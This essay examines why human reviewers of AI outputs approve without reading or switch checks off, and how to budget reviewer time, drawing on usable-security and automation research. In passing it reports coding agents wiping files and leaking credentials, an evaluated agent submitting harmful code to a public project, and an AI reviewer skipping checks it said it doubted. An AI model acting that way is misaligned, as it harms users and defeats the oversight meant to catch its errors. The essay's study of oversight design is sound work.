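# Why human reviewers of AI outputs rubber-stamp or bypass checks, and how to design checks they can keep up

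## Human checks on AI outputs and how they lapse

A *review step* is any point at which a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor reads a consultation note that a program has drafted, a lawyer reads an AI-drafted brief, or a programmer decides whether to let an AI agent run a command. Organisations rely on these steps to stop wrong or harmful outputs, but the steps often stop very few, for reasons that researchers in computer security, medicine and industrial control were studying decades before AI agents existed.

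A developer using a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on the developer's own computer, might be asked to approve a shell command for the eightieth time in a day. The first seventy-nine commands were harmless, the developer is thinking about a bug in another file, and clicking yes is the quickest way to dismiss the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of such security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day for users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have by default used an automated check to make many of these decisions, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

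### Three kinds of review step

Permission prompts are the clearest case of *approving an action*. The software around the model, called the harness, intercepts a command, displays it and waits for an answer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The damage ranged from overwritten source code to wiped drives and leaked credentials. An agent normally has all of the user's privileges, so approving a single command can cause serious damage. The user has to judge the command from its text alone, and has to interrupt other work to read it.

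*Checking a work product* means reading something longer, such as code, a medical note or a legal brief, which the reviewer can usually correct as well as reject. In medicine the common case is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic with notes in Dutch, where the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reports no fun. Anyone who reads the note will notice those errors. A tired reader could miss the error in another draft, which advised a cardiology patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. Worse errors can appear in notes that read well. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists drafts that turn a symptom the patient denied into one the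 patient has, or a relative's illness into the patient's own, and warns that fluent prose may discourage the scrutiny needed to find such errors.

The remaining kind is *signing a decision about a person*. A caseworker confirms a system's recommendation to refuse a benefit, or a recruiter signs off a ranking that ends somebody's application. There may be little to read. The signature makes the system's output an official act, the person it concerns is usually absent, and in some fields the law requires human oversight of the system. There is less direct evidence on how carefully people sign these decisions than on how carefully they check code or medical notes. The nearest evidence comes from patent offices and doesn't involve AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they get for each application. They search less and grant more, and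 the patents they grant are on average less valid. Rejecting an application means writing out reasons, so granting it is easier for an examiner short of time. In a benefits office, refusing might be easier. The tendency to favour whichever answer takes less work probably carries over.

### Rubber-stamping, bypass and plain inability

*Rubber-stamping* is approving an output without the examination that the review step is meant to ensure. The developer who presses yes on the eightieth box without reading it has rubber-stamped a command. *Bypass* is avoiding the review step by switching it off, pre-approving a whole class of outputs or handing the check to something else. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" on the eightieth box, later commands of that sort will run without the developer seeing them.

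AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a case in which a lawyer handed a check over to the AI system whose output was in doubt. A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft of an AI-assisted brief. The lawyer asked the system, Claude, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either absent from earlier rulings or misrepresented in the brief.

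Handing a check to a machine does not necessarily make outcomes worse. By Anthropic's own measurements, its automated check stops more dangerous commands than people do. "Bypass" describes what the reviewer did, whatever the result. When a tool's maker moves the check to a machine for all users, as Anthropic did in August, individual users are no longer bypassing it.

A reviewer may read an output with full attention and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong, which is different from both lapses. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displayed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a chained shell script that tested whether the file existed, made the substitution and searched the result, with an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py`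 looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues list problems with user review among the causes in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of the 105, actions ran on automatic approval, a setting users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide, and some reports fall into both groups. These counts don't show how common either problem is in ordinary use, because the reports come largely from issue trackers, forums and social media, where people post when something has gone wrong. The study doesn't separately count careless approvals of single prompts. They would be hard to count because the log of an approval looks the same whether or not anybody read the command, while a changed setting leaves a trace in a file.

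A rough way to tell inability from rubber-stamping is to imagine the same reviewer with an hour to spare. If the reviewer would still miss the error, more diligence won't help, and the reviewer needs better information or the job needs a different checker. In practice the two overlap. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompts that are both frequent and uninformative drive users to allow everything, which is a fairly reasonable response to questions they can't answer.

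*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that some checks are impossible from the outset. It discusses operators in process plants, with examples from flight decks. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, then asks a person to make sure it decides correctly. The person cannot follow the decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". The argument applies only partly to AI outputs, because checking them is often far easier than producing them. For example, looking up whether a case cited in a legal brief exists takes a minute, however long the brief took to write.

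### What an approval rate leaves out

Three quantities are enough to describe how a review step performs. The *error rate* is the share of outputs reaching the reviewer that are wrong or harmful. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops. A *false alarm* is a rejection of, or a warning about, an acceptable output. The table gives invented figures for three reviewers who each receive 100 outputs.

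| | Wrong outputs received | Wrong outputs stopped | False alarms | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 50% |
| Reviewer C | 10 | 1 | 2 | 97% | 10% |

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes that figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, while granting that most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic may well be right, but the approval rate cannot establish it, because a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were acceptable. Reviewers of very different accuracy can have the same approval rate. Suppose three reviewers each approve 97 of 100 outputs. Reviewer A stops all three wrong outputs in the batch. Reviewer B stops two of four wrong outputs and also rejects a good one. Reviewer C lets nine wrong outputs through.

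Naito expresses the difficulty in terms of the number of outputs (*V*), the probability that an output contains an error (*p*) and the probability that the reviewer detects it (*d*). The reviewer misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*) errors, and the institution sees only the *V* × *p* × *d* that the reviewer catches. Reviewer C lets nine errors through and has one on record, while Reviewer A has three on record. A manager comparing the two records would conclude that C's outputs were better, and might reasonably decide that C could take on more of them.

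To find the error rate, someone has to review a sample of outputs a second time. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians then checked 356 of the notes for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Such a review finds only the errors that physicians notice, so it gives a lower bound. Counting edits is of limited help. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an earlier analysis found that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing them. This is decent evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping, since someone had to open each of those drafts to change it. But the final notes were also somewhat shorter than the drafts, and a doctor can shorten a paragraph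 without noticing a false statement in it.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing the right answers in advance, which usually means planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the outputs. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition refused about 60% of the overreaching actions that the prompts showed them. The tasks and actions differed, and the gap between the results is a good reason not to treat the catch rate as a fixed human trait.

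Human review can also work outside planned tests. When an AI agent under evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted harmful code to a public software project in July 2026, a human maintainer spotted and rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

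### What earlier research established

Most of the explanations for these lapses come from three older lines of research. Usable security research examines whether people can live with the protections that security departments give them. Alarm research examines how nurses, pilots and plant operators respond to warnings, many of which are false. The third line builds on Bainbridge's paper on automation. Researchers in all three attribute lapses more to the design of the task than to the character of the person doing it.

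Bainbridge begins with designers who consider the operator unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, a major one being to watch the automatic system for failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can take over the watching, but too many flashing red lights confuse people, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm system itself breaks down. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, so the operator is out of practice when the system fails and someone has to take over. Managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings in a log, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing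 what they are."

The half-hour limit does not transfer directly to people reviewing AI outputs, because the developer with eighty prompts is answering questions all afternoon, not watching a dial that rarely moves. The logbook is a closer match, because it also required a regular physical response as proof of attention, and operators could give that response without paying attention. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that over three decades technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and add that long use of such systems wears down the critical skills that oversight depends on. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents consists of developers' accounts of their own experience, so the claim of lasting damage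 to skills is less secure than the claim about attention.

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), the founding text of usable security, drew on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. The security departments in the study took such habits as proof that users were careless by nature, but users gave other reasons. One had to change a password every month and could no longer remember it. People who worked in teams also shared individual passwords, because the rule against sharing made no sense to them. At a construction company where the threats were obvious, users took exemplary care of their own passwords. These are self-reports, and the comparison between firms is informal, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that some people are careless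 by nature.

Individual character still plays some part. One of Adams and Sasse's interviewees cheerfully admitted using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would take the blame if anything went wrong. Courts hold the individual lawyer responsible for an unchecked brief. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* cites a database of more than 1,600 cases worldwide in which courts have flagged AI hallucinations, mostly citations to rulings that do not exist. But a court may also require changes at the lawyer's firm. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that when a federal judge in Maine sanctioned a lawyer over unchecked AI citations in May 2026, the lawyer had to attend a course on generative AI and set up "clear procedures" at the firm to prevent a repeat.

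## The compliance budget: effort as a limited supply

The "clear procedures" that the Maine judge demanded will take time on every brief, on top of the rules the firm's lawyers already follow. The *compliance budget* is the limited amount of effort that a person will put into following an organisation's rules before starting to skip them. The idea comes from computer security. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the actual or expected burden of complying against the benefits to themselves and the organisation.

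### What employees count as a cost

Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lists the burdens of security tasks as physical and mental effort, delays to the employee's main work, failed attempts and having to start again after an interruption. Employees also consider whether they might be punished and whether the organisation might lose money or reputation. How burdensome a task feels to them matters more than how long it takes. For example, a ten-second prompt that breaks a programmer's concentration can seem more burdensome than a two-minute form at the end of the day.

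Calling compliance a budget implies that perceived effort adds up across tasks, so whether an employee follows one rule depends partly on how much effort the others have already taken. An employee may refuse the twentieth request of the day after agreeing to an identical first request that morning, because of the eighteen in between. In one example from Sasse's slides, a user spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. That comes to 12 hours in a month of 20 working days, before any time for encryption, software patches or training.

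Moore, Ickes and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy*, set the idea out as four principles, which they credit to Beautement and Sasse:

- There is a limit to the perceived effort an employee will spend on security.
- Employees are therefore less likely to follow a rule that seems to cost much more than it is worth.
- Effort accumulates, and employees who have reached the limit become less likely to follow any rule that takes effort.
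- The faster they approach the limit, the less likely they are to comply.

Moore and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an indifference curve, with cost on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis. At any point on the curve, an employee would be equally content to comply or not. Employees follow the rules that lie above and to the left of the curve and break those that lie below and to the right. For example, a rule about locking the screen might start just above the curve. If the company then shortens the time before screens lock, employees have to type their passwords more often, and the rule moves to the right until it crosses the curve. One way to show the accumulated load is to raise the whole curve as the day goes on, so that a request of the same cost needs a larger benefit for the employee to comply. Moore and colleagues point out that employees don't consciously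 do this calculation.

The threshold varies between people and from moment to moment, as Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009) noted. Beautement and colleagues argue that an organisation can also shift where its employees perceive the threshold to be, through design, culture, monitoring and sanctions. Better design makes a rule easier to follow. If colleagues take security seriously, following the rule seems more worthwhile. Monitoring and sanctions make skipping it riskier.

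Password rules are the best-documented example of the design route. University College London's *Human-centred security policy* describes a 2003 analysis of login records for hundreds of users, which suggested that allowing ten attempts instead of three would take up less of people's working time. The British government's 2015 password guidance drew on this research. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later defended the change by citing Sasse's estimate that the old rules were equivalent to memorising a new 600-digit number every month, which no amount of monitoring could have made possible.

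### Rules in competition with the job

*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a later and larger study, drew on 126 interviews at a major energy company with staff in Britain and the United States. The company had promised no reprisals, and most employees admitted to breaking security policy in their daily work. The main reason they gave was that the rules got in the way of the job.

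Half of the interviewees had shared passwords so that colleagues could get into a system quickly, because changing the official permissions "would take ages". Some managers described this as normal for people who had just joined a project. Fifty-three percent had also put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives, which were faster and easier to use than the encrypted ones the company issued. The researchers analysed all 126 interviews for comments about access to systems, but only a subset for everything else, so the USB figure probably comes from fewer people.

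Effort wasn't the only explanation. Some employees misunderstood the risk, such as those who assumed that a Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop. Others could not comply however hard they tried. The company told staff to keep files on a network drive that was too small to hold them, and its encrypted USB drives were too small for some files people had to move. A limited budget of effort doesn't explain either group's behavior well. The first group needed to have the risk explained, and the second needed more storage.

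The researchers then asked 1,256 employees to respond to written scenarios. In one, a team with a deadline has to share a large set of files, some members lack permission to open them, and arranging access takes about a week. The most common choice, made by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole team. The same respondents rated this the second riskiest option, at 4 out of 5 for severity. In their comments, most described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only possible.

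All four options broke the policy, so the 32.6% measures which breach people preferred, not how many would have waited a week for permission. The severity ratings are more informative. They show that the people who chose to email the files knew it was risky, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that organisations are complicit because they reward productivity, leave obstructive rules in place and rarely carry out the punishments they threaten. One company in the paper declares any breach of its principal security rules grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would mean dismissing half its workforce every month.

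### How strong is the evidence for a limit?

Seventeen interviews are enough to discover which burdens people care about, but not how much effort they will give, or whether compliance drops suddenly at a threshold or declines gradually. The energy company study has many more participants, but most of its examples concern a single rule that was too burdensome. An employee who lends a colleague a password because the official route takes a week hasn't necessarily run out of effort, and would probably do the same when fresh. These examples are good evidence that people break rules that obstruct their work, but much weaker evidence for the budget's central claim, that effort spent on one rule reduces compliance with another.

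Surveys link the perceived burden of following a security policy to lower compliance. Moore and colleagues reproduce the results of a 2019 meta-analysis of 95 studies, in which perceived burden correlated with compliance at −0.568, a large effect by the standards of behavioural research. Severity of punishment correlated at 0.323 and rewards at only 0.09. But the correlation for burden varied widely by region, from −0.896 in six European studies to −0.266 in ten North American ones and −0.129 in eight from the Asia-Pacific region, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The correlations also don't establish causation, since people who already dislike a rule may describe it as more of a burden.

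The budget also has no agreed unit. If the limit depends on perceived effort, an outsider can tell that an employee has reached it only when the employee stops complying, so the theory can explain any lapse after the fact. Researchers can ask people to rate their workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, but a manager can't use a rating to predict how many more checks somebody will do this afternoon. Sasse and Rashid (2021), in *Human Factors*, suggest time as a simple substitute. A manager can measure how much time a rule takes before introducing it, although this leaves out the irritation of being interrupted.

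Sasse co-wrote most of the work described here, including the original paper, the energy company study and the textbook chapter that suggests measuring time. This is no reason to doubt the interviews, but it means the idea has had fewer independent tests than the number of publications suggests. Moore and colleagues, who built the simulation, are a separate group, but they calibrated it to the existing studies, so its agreement with those studies adds little evidence.

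### Willpower or working hours

The word "budget" suggests a comparison with *ego depletion*, the psychological theory that self-control draws on a limited inner supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If the compliance budget worked this way, an employee who spent the morning on passwords would be less able to check carefully in the afternoon, however much time was left.

The theory has fared badly in large replications. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Participants did two tasks in a row, the first designed to use up self-control in some of them. The effect on the second task was 0.04 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

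Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, psychologists who had done much of the earlier work on the theory, objected that the procedure might not have produced depletion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* reports their objection, along with the replicators' caution that theirs was only one source of data. Vohs then led a second project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, in which each laboratory used one of two procedures. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports an effect of 0.06 of a standard deviation, again not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under the modest effect of around 0.30 that the team had specified as the alternative. A further analysis supported the two hypotheses about equally, and exploratory tests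 suggested a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. A small effect is still possible, but it could not explain why half the staff of a company share their passwords.

Most of the compliance budget idea doesn't depend on this theory. The idea came from interviews about work, and it makes at least as much sense as a claim about time and priorities. An employee has fixed hours and a manager who wants the main job finished. Sasse and Rashid distinguish production tasks, which people regard as their job, from enabling tasks such as security and safety, which protect the organisation over the longer term. People have a sense of how much of the day enabling tasks deserve, and become more likely to bypass these tasks as they add up.

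On this reading, the working day still sets a limit. The time demands of separate duties still add up, because ten minutes spent on one aren't available for another. The budget also still caps what any set of security measures can achieve, since a rule that nobody has time to follow protects nothing. Unlike the idea of a mental fuel tank, this reading also explains why an approaching deadline makes people drop a rule at once, before they have spent any effort on it.

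The claim that it matters how fast people use up the budget is harder to defend. If the budget consists of hours, using them up quickly does no special harm unless it conflicts with a deadline. The claim that performing one duty reduces a person's capacity for unrelated ones also loses its support. People do get tired over a long shift, and laboratory tasks lasting a few minutes can't show that four hours of review is harmless. But getting tired from long work at one task is different from using up a general reserve of willpower that every rule draws on.

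If willpower is the limit, the employer should schedule checks early in the day and provide breaks, but if time is the limit, the employer should set hours aside for checking and take other work away. An organisation could test which limit applies by giving some reviewers an hour reserved for checking at the end of a busy day, with nothing else due. If their checks are as good as their morning checks, time was the problem. The replication results make this the more likely explanation.

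### A reviewer with 90 minutes

A person who checks AI outputs usually has other enabling tasks. Sasse and Rashid mention safety, diversity training and various regulatory regimes, which compete with security for the same time. A doctor who checks AI-drafted notes also has mandatory training to complete and passwords to reset. The team that introduces the AI system may rightly consider its review step small, without knowing what other departments have already asked for.

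AI adds a difficulty that passwords didn't have. When people write their own reports, the time writing takes limits how many there are to check. A system that drafts reports removes that limit without giving reviewers more time.

Suppose a reviewer has 90 minutes a day for checking, and a proper check takes 4 minutes. The reviewer can properly check 22 outputs a day. If 60 arrive, proper checks would take four hours, so either 38 outputs pass unread or the reviewer looks at all 60 for 90 seconds each. The table shows how this changes with the number of outputs, assuming that a proper check catches 90% of the wrong ones and that the reviewer picks which outputs to check at random.

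| Outputs arriving | Minutes needed for proper checks | Share checked properly | Catch rate if the rest pass unread | Seconds per output if all get equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 90% | 270 |
| 40 | 160 | 55% | 50% | 135 |
| 60 | 240 | 37% | 33% | 90 |
| 100 | 400 | 22% | 20% | 54 |

At 60 outputs a day, even an excellent reviewer stops only a third of the errors. Spreading the time evenly does better only if a 90-second look catches more than a third of them, which depends on the kind of error. Ninety seconds may be plenty to spot that a scribe has recorded a stomach drug as plant care, but it is probably useless for a long script whose danger lies in another file it calls. Either way, the reviewer has worked the full 90 minutes, and the log may well show 60 approvals.

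Reviewers under this kind of pressure are likely to keep approving outputs but read less. Sasse and Rashid observe that most people would rather take on extra physical work than extra mental work, especially if the physical work is routine. They mention employees who install mouse-jiggling software so that their screens never lock. Checking an output takes thought, but the system requires only a routine click of approval before the output takes effect.

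The calculation understates the reviewer's workload in some respects. Four minutes is an average, and one difficult output that takes 20 minutes uses up the time for five average ones. Sasse and Rashid describe the same problem with passwords, which take a few seconds on a normal day but 20 minutes on the phone to a help desk after a holiday. Interruptions also add time. Reading 80 permission prompts at ten seconds each takes a developer about 13 minutes, but if it takes another minute to get back to work after each one, the total is 93 minutes. Reviewing outputs in one batch avoids most of that extra time, although an agent that needs permission to continue can't always wait for the next batch.

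Still, the organisation could increase the 90 minutes. Suppose the same reviewer used to write ten reports a day at half an hour each, which took five hours. Checking 60 AI drafts properly takes four. The organisation could have six times as many reports, all properly checked, with an hour to spare, if it gave some of the time saved on writing to checking. Reviewers run short of time when it uses the whole saving for extra output and expects them to fit checking around their other work. Kirlappos and colleagues found the same conflict at the energy company, where management set high targets for both productivity and security and left employees to reconcile them.

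For that reason Sasse and Rashid recommend, following Beautement and colleagues, that security specialists agree with line managers how much time is available for enabling tasks and how much of it security can have. For AI review, they would also need to estimate how many outputs will arrive and how long a proper check takes. In the example, the reviewer has enough time if they get four hours, if only 22 outputs need human review, or if each output can be checked just as well in 90 seconds.

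The four-minute estimate has to come from checks done properly, preferably by experienced staff working on realistic outputs before the system goes live. An average from the logs of reviewers who are already overloaded would be misleading. If they have been spending 90 seconds on each of 60 outputs a day, that average will make 90 minutes a day look like exactly enough.

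## When skipping a check is the rational choice

A reviewer who has time to check every output may still decide that checking isn't worth it. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore computer security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's website to steal passwords. Security experts advised people to read web addresses closely. Herley put the share of users who fell victim each year at 0.37% and assumed each victim lost ten hours sorting out the damage. Spread over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes each per year. Reading addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it prevented every attack, following the advice would take up 164 times as much of users' time as phishing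 did.

Even when the stolen money is counted, the advice isn't worth users' time. Herley estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, and banks appeared to absorb most of that. Herley thought experts overrated their advice because they focused on the harm to a victim, while users cared about the average harm. The experts also treated users' time as if it had no value.

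The minute a day and the ten hours are round assumptions, but even at ten seconds a day, reading addresses would take up 27 times as much of users' time as phishing does. A more serious problem is that some people have far more to lose than the average user, such as a clerk who approves a company's payments, so Herley suggests aiming advice at the people most at risk. Herley also did not study how users decide. Ignoring the advice saved time by these estimates, but users may have ignored it without ever thinking about it.

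### The reviewer's break-even point

The same reasoning applies to a single check of an AI output. Checking pays the reviewer only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the error rate as the reviewer perceives it, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error that is there, *L* is the loss that falls on the reviewer when an error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error leads to 120 minutes of complaints and rework for the reviewer. Checking a wrong output then saves the reviewer 0.6 × 120 = 72 minutes on average. Most outputs are right, and checking those saves nothing, so checking every output saves time overall only if more than 4 in 72 (5.6%) are wrong.

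Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. The value of a check to the reviewer falls from 7.2 minutes to 1.4, less than the 4 minutes it takes, so it is no longer rational for the reviewer to check any outputs. If the organisation loses 3,000 minutes to each missed error, a check at the 2% error rate is still worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 3,000 = 36 minutes to it, nine times as long as the check takes. The organisation breaks even at an error rate of 0.22% and the reviewer at 5.6%. Between those rates, the organisation wants a check that the reviewer has good reason to skip.

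| Error rate | Value of a check to the reviewer (minutes) | Value to the organisation (minutes) | Does a 4-minute check pay the reviewer? | Errors getting through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 180 | Yes | 40 |
| 6% | 4.3 | 108 | Yes | 24 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 90 | No | 50 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 36 | No | 20 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 3.6 | No | 2 |

The last column assumes that reviewers check only when they gain from it. Replacing a model that is wrong 6% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time then doubles the number of errors that get through, because the reviewer stops checking. But results can still improve when reviewers check less. The 2% model with no checking lets fewer errors through than the 10% model with full checking, although checking its outputs would stop another 12 errors per 1,000. The organisation could also lose this gain by producing more. If it uses the 2%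 model to make three times as many outputs, 60 errors get through where 40 did before. Naito makes the same point about improving models in general, that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

*L* is smaller than it may look. It must be discounted by the chance that nobody traces the error back to the reviewer, so a 480-minute penalty that applies one time in four counts as 120 minutes. The time the reviewer spends on a caught error must also be subtracted. If repairing each error takes the reviewer 30 minutes, catching one saves only 90 minutes, and the break-even rate rises to 7.4%.

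*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a more general version, in which a worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. As in the example above, the worker and the institution have separate losses from failure. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to the institution once they have AI. Others delegate too much and become less valuable, even though they all choose rationally and none misjudges the AI. In some cases a better AI makes a worker's results worse. Small differences between workers can also produce completely different behaviour, as they do on either side of the 5.6% line.

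Real reviewers can also check a little. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who decides how many minutes to spend on a draft, with each further minute less likely to turn up an error than the one before. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. In Lijo's example, an error that is there takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it gets through. The right amount of checking is then about 12 minutes per draft at a 10% error rate and about 4 minutes at 2%, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. A more accurate AI model saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops altogether. Making errors quicker to find does improve accuracy, because a minute of checking is then more likely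 to find an error that is there.

### Do people check less when the AI is better?

An older experiment, with prediction algorithms instead of language models, supports a qualified yes. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested the applicants, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they were told which. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

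Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed its advice about 74% of the time, against 53% for those with the weaker one. Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds on each application, about the same as those with the better algorithm, while those with the weaker algorithm slowed down to about 30. The formula predicts the gap between the two AI groups. It doesn't predict that recruiters would spend longer with the weaker algorithm than with no AI, although weighing a doubtful recommendation against their own opinion may take extra time.

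Recruiters' choices of whom to interview provide only thin evidence for the paper's better-known claim, that recruiters with the worse algorithm made better decisions. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, about 74.4% with the better algorithm and 75.4% with the worse one, but the difference between the two algorithms was not statistically significant. Recruiters with the worse algorithm did better only on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, and that result was of borderline significance.

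Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters overrode the 85% algorithm often enough to lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy compared with using the algorithm alone. Collins also notes that the instructions for the two algorithms differed in both the accuracy figure and the wording ("a few mistakes" in one, "some mistakes" in the other), so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters were reacting to. Collins expects the difference in time and effort to hold up better than the difference in accuracy. The formula leaves out the damage Collins describes because it assumes that a check can only help. A reviewer who is worse than the AI at the task can turn right answers into wrong ones, in which case even a check that takes no time or effort may not be worth having.

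Lijo ran a more direct test in 2026, but on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. Its instructions gave the drafter's error rate and said that checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while an error that reached the client would count as 600 minutes lost. A full check found every planted error, so the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. At a stated error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of the briefs, and at 10% and above, it checked every figure in all of them.

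Lijo then told the model reviewing the drafts that 3% of them contained an error, when the true share was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing.

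A model doing the arithmetic in its instructions doesn't prove that people do similar arithmetic in their heads. The result matters more directly to organisations that use AI reviewers, which may skip checks for the same reason a person would. It also shows that a reviewer can stop checking without being tired or bored.

For people, the closest evidence concerns the other terms of the formula. According to Lijo's summary, experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong AI outputs. Participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. If that is right, people accept wrong outputs partly because checking doesn't seem worth the effort,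 and an organisation can change that.

Paying for accuracy doesn't reliably make people check more carefully, however. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus neither raised their overall accuracy nor reduced their overreliance on the AI assistance. This result is consistent with the cost-benefit account. A bonus raises what a rater stands to lose, but if the rater can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, *d* is close to zero and no bonus makes checking worthwhile. An 80% threshold also gives raters little reason to make an extra effort if they expect to finish well above or well below it.

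*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed programmers on how they verify complicated logic in code changes written by people and by AI. They didn't report significantly more kinds of check for AI-written code, but the checks were different. Some asked the agent to explain suspicious logic or split its work into smaller changes, and some rejected a change until a person could explain it. Several of these tactics make each check easier or move work back to the code's author. The number of methods doesn't show how much time programmers spent on each, so the survey can't confirm or refute the prediction that they put in less effort as the models improve.

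### Quotas, deadlines and blame

Organisations control much of what goes into the formula. For a reviewer with a daily quota, a four-minute check takes time and also puts the quota at risk. If a wrong decision harms a customer who rarely complains, the reviewer bears little of the loss. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported both conditions in their 2023 investigation of the American health insurer Cigna.

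Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a program to flag claims for tests and procedures that weren't on its accepted list for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents.

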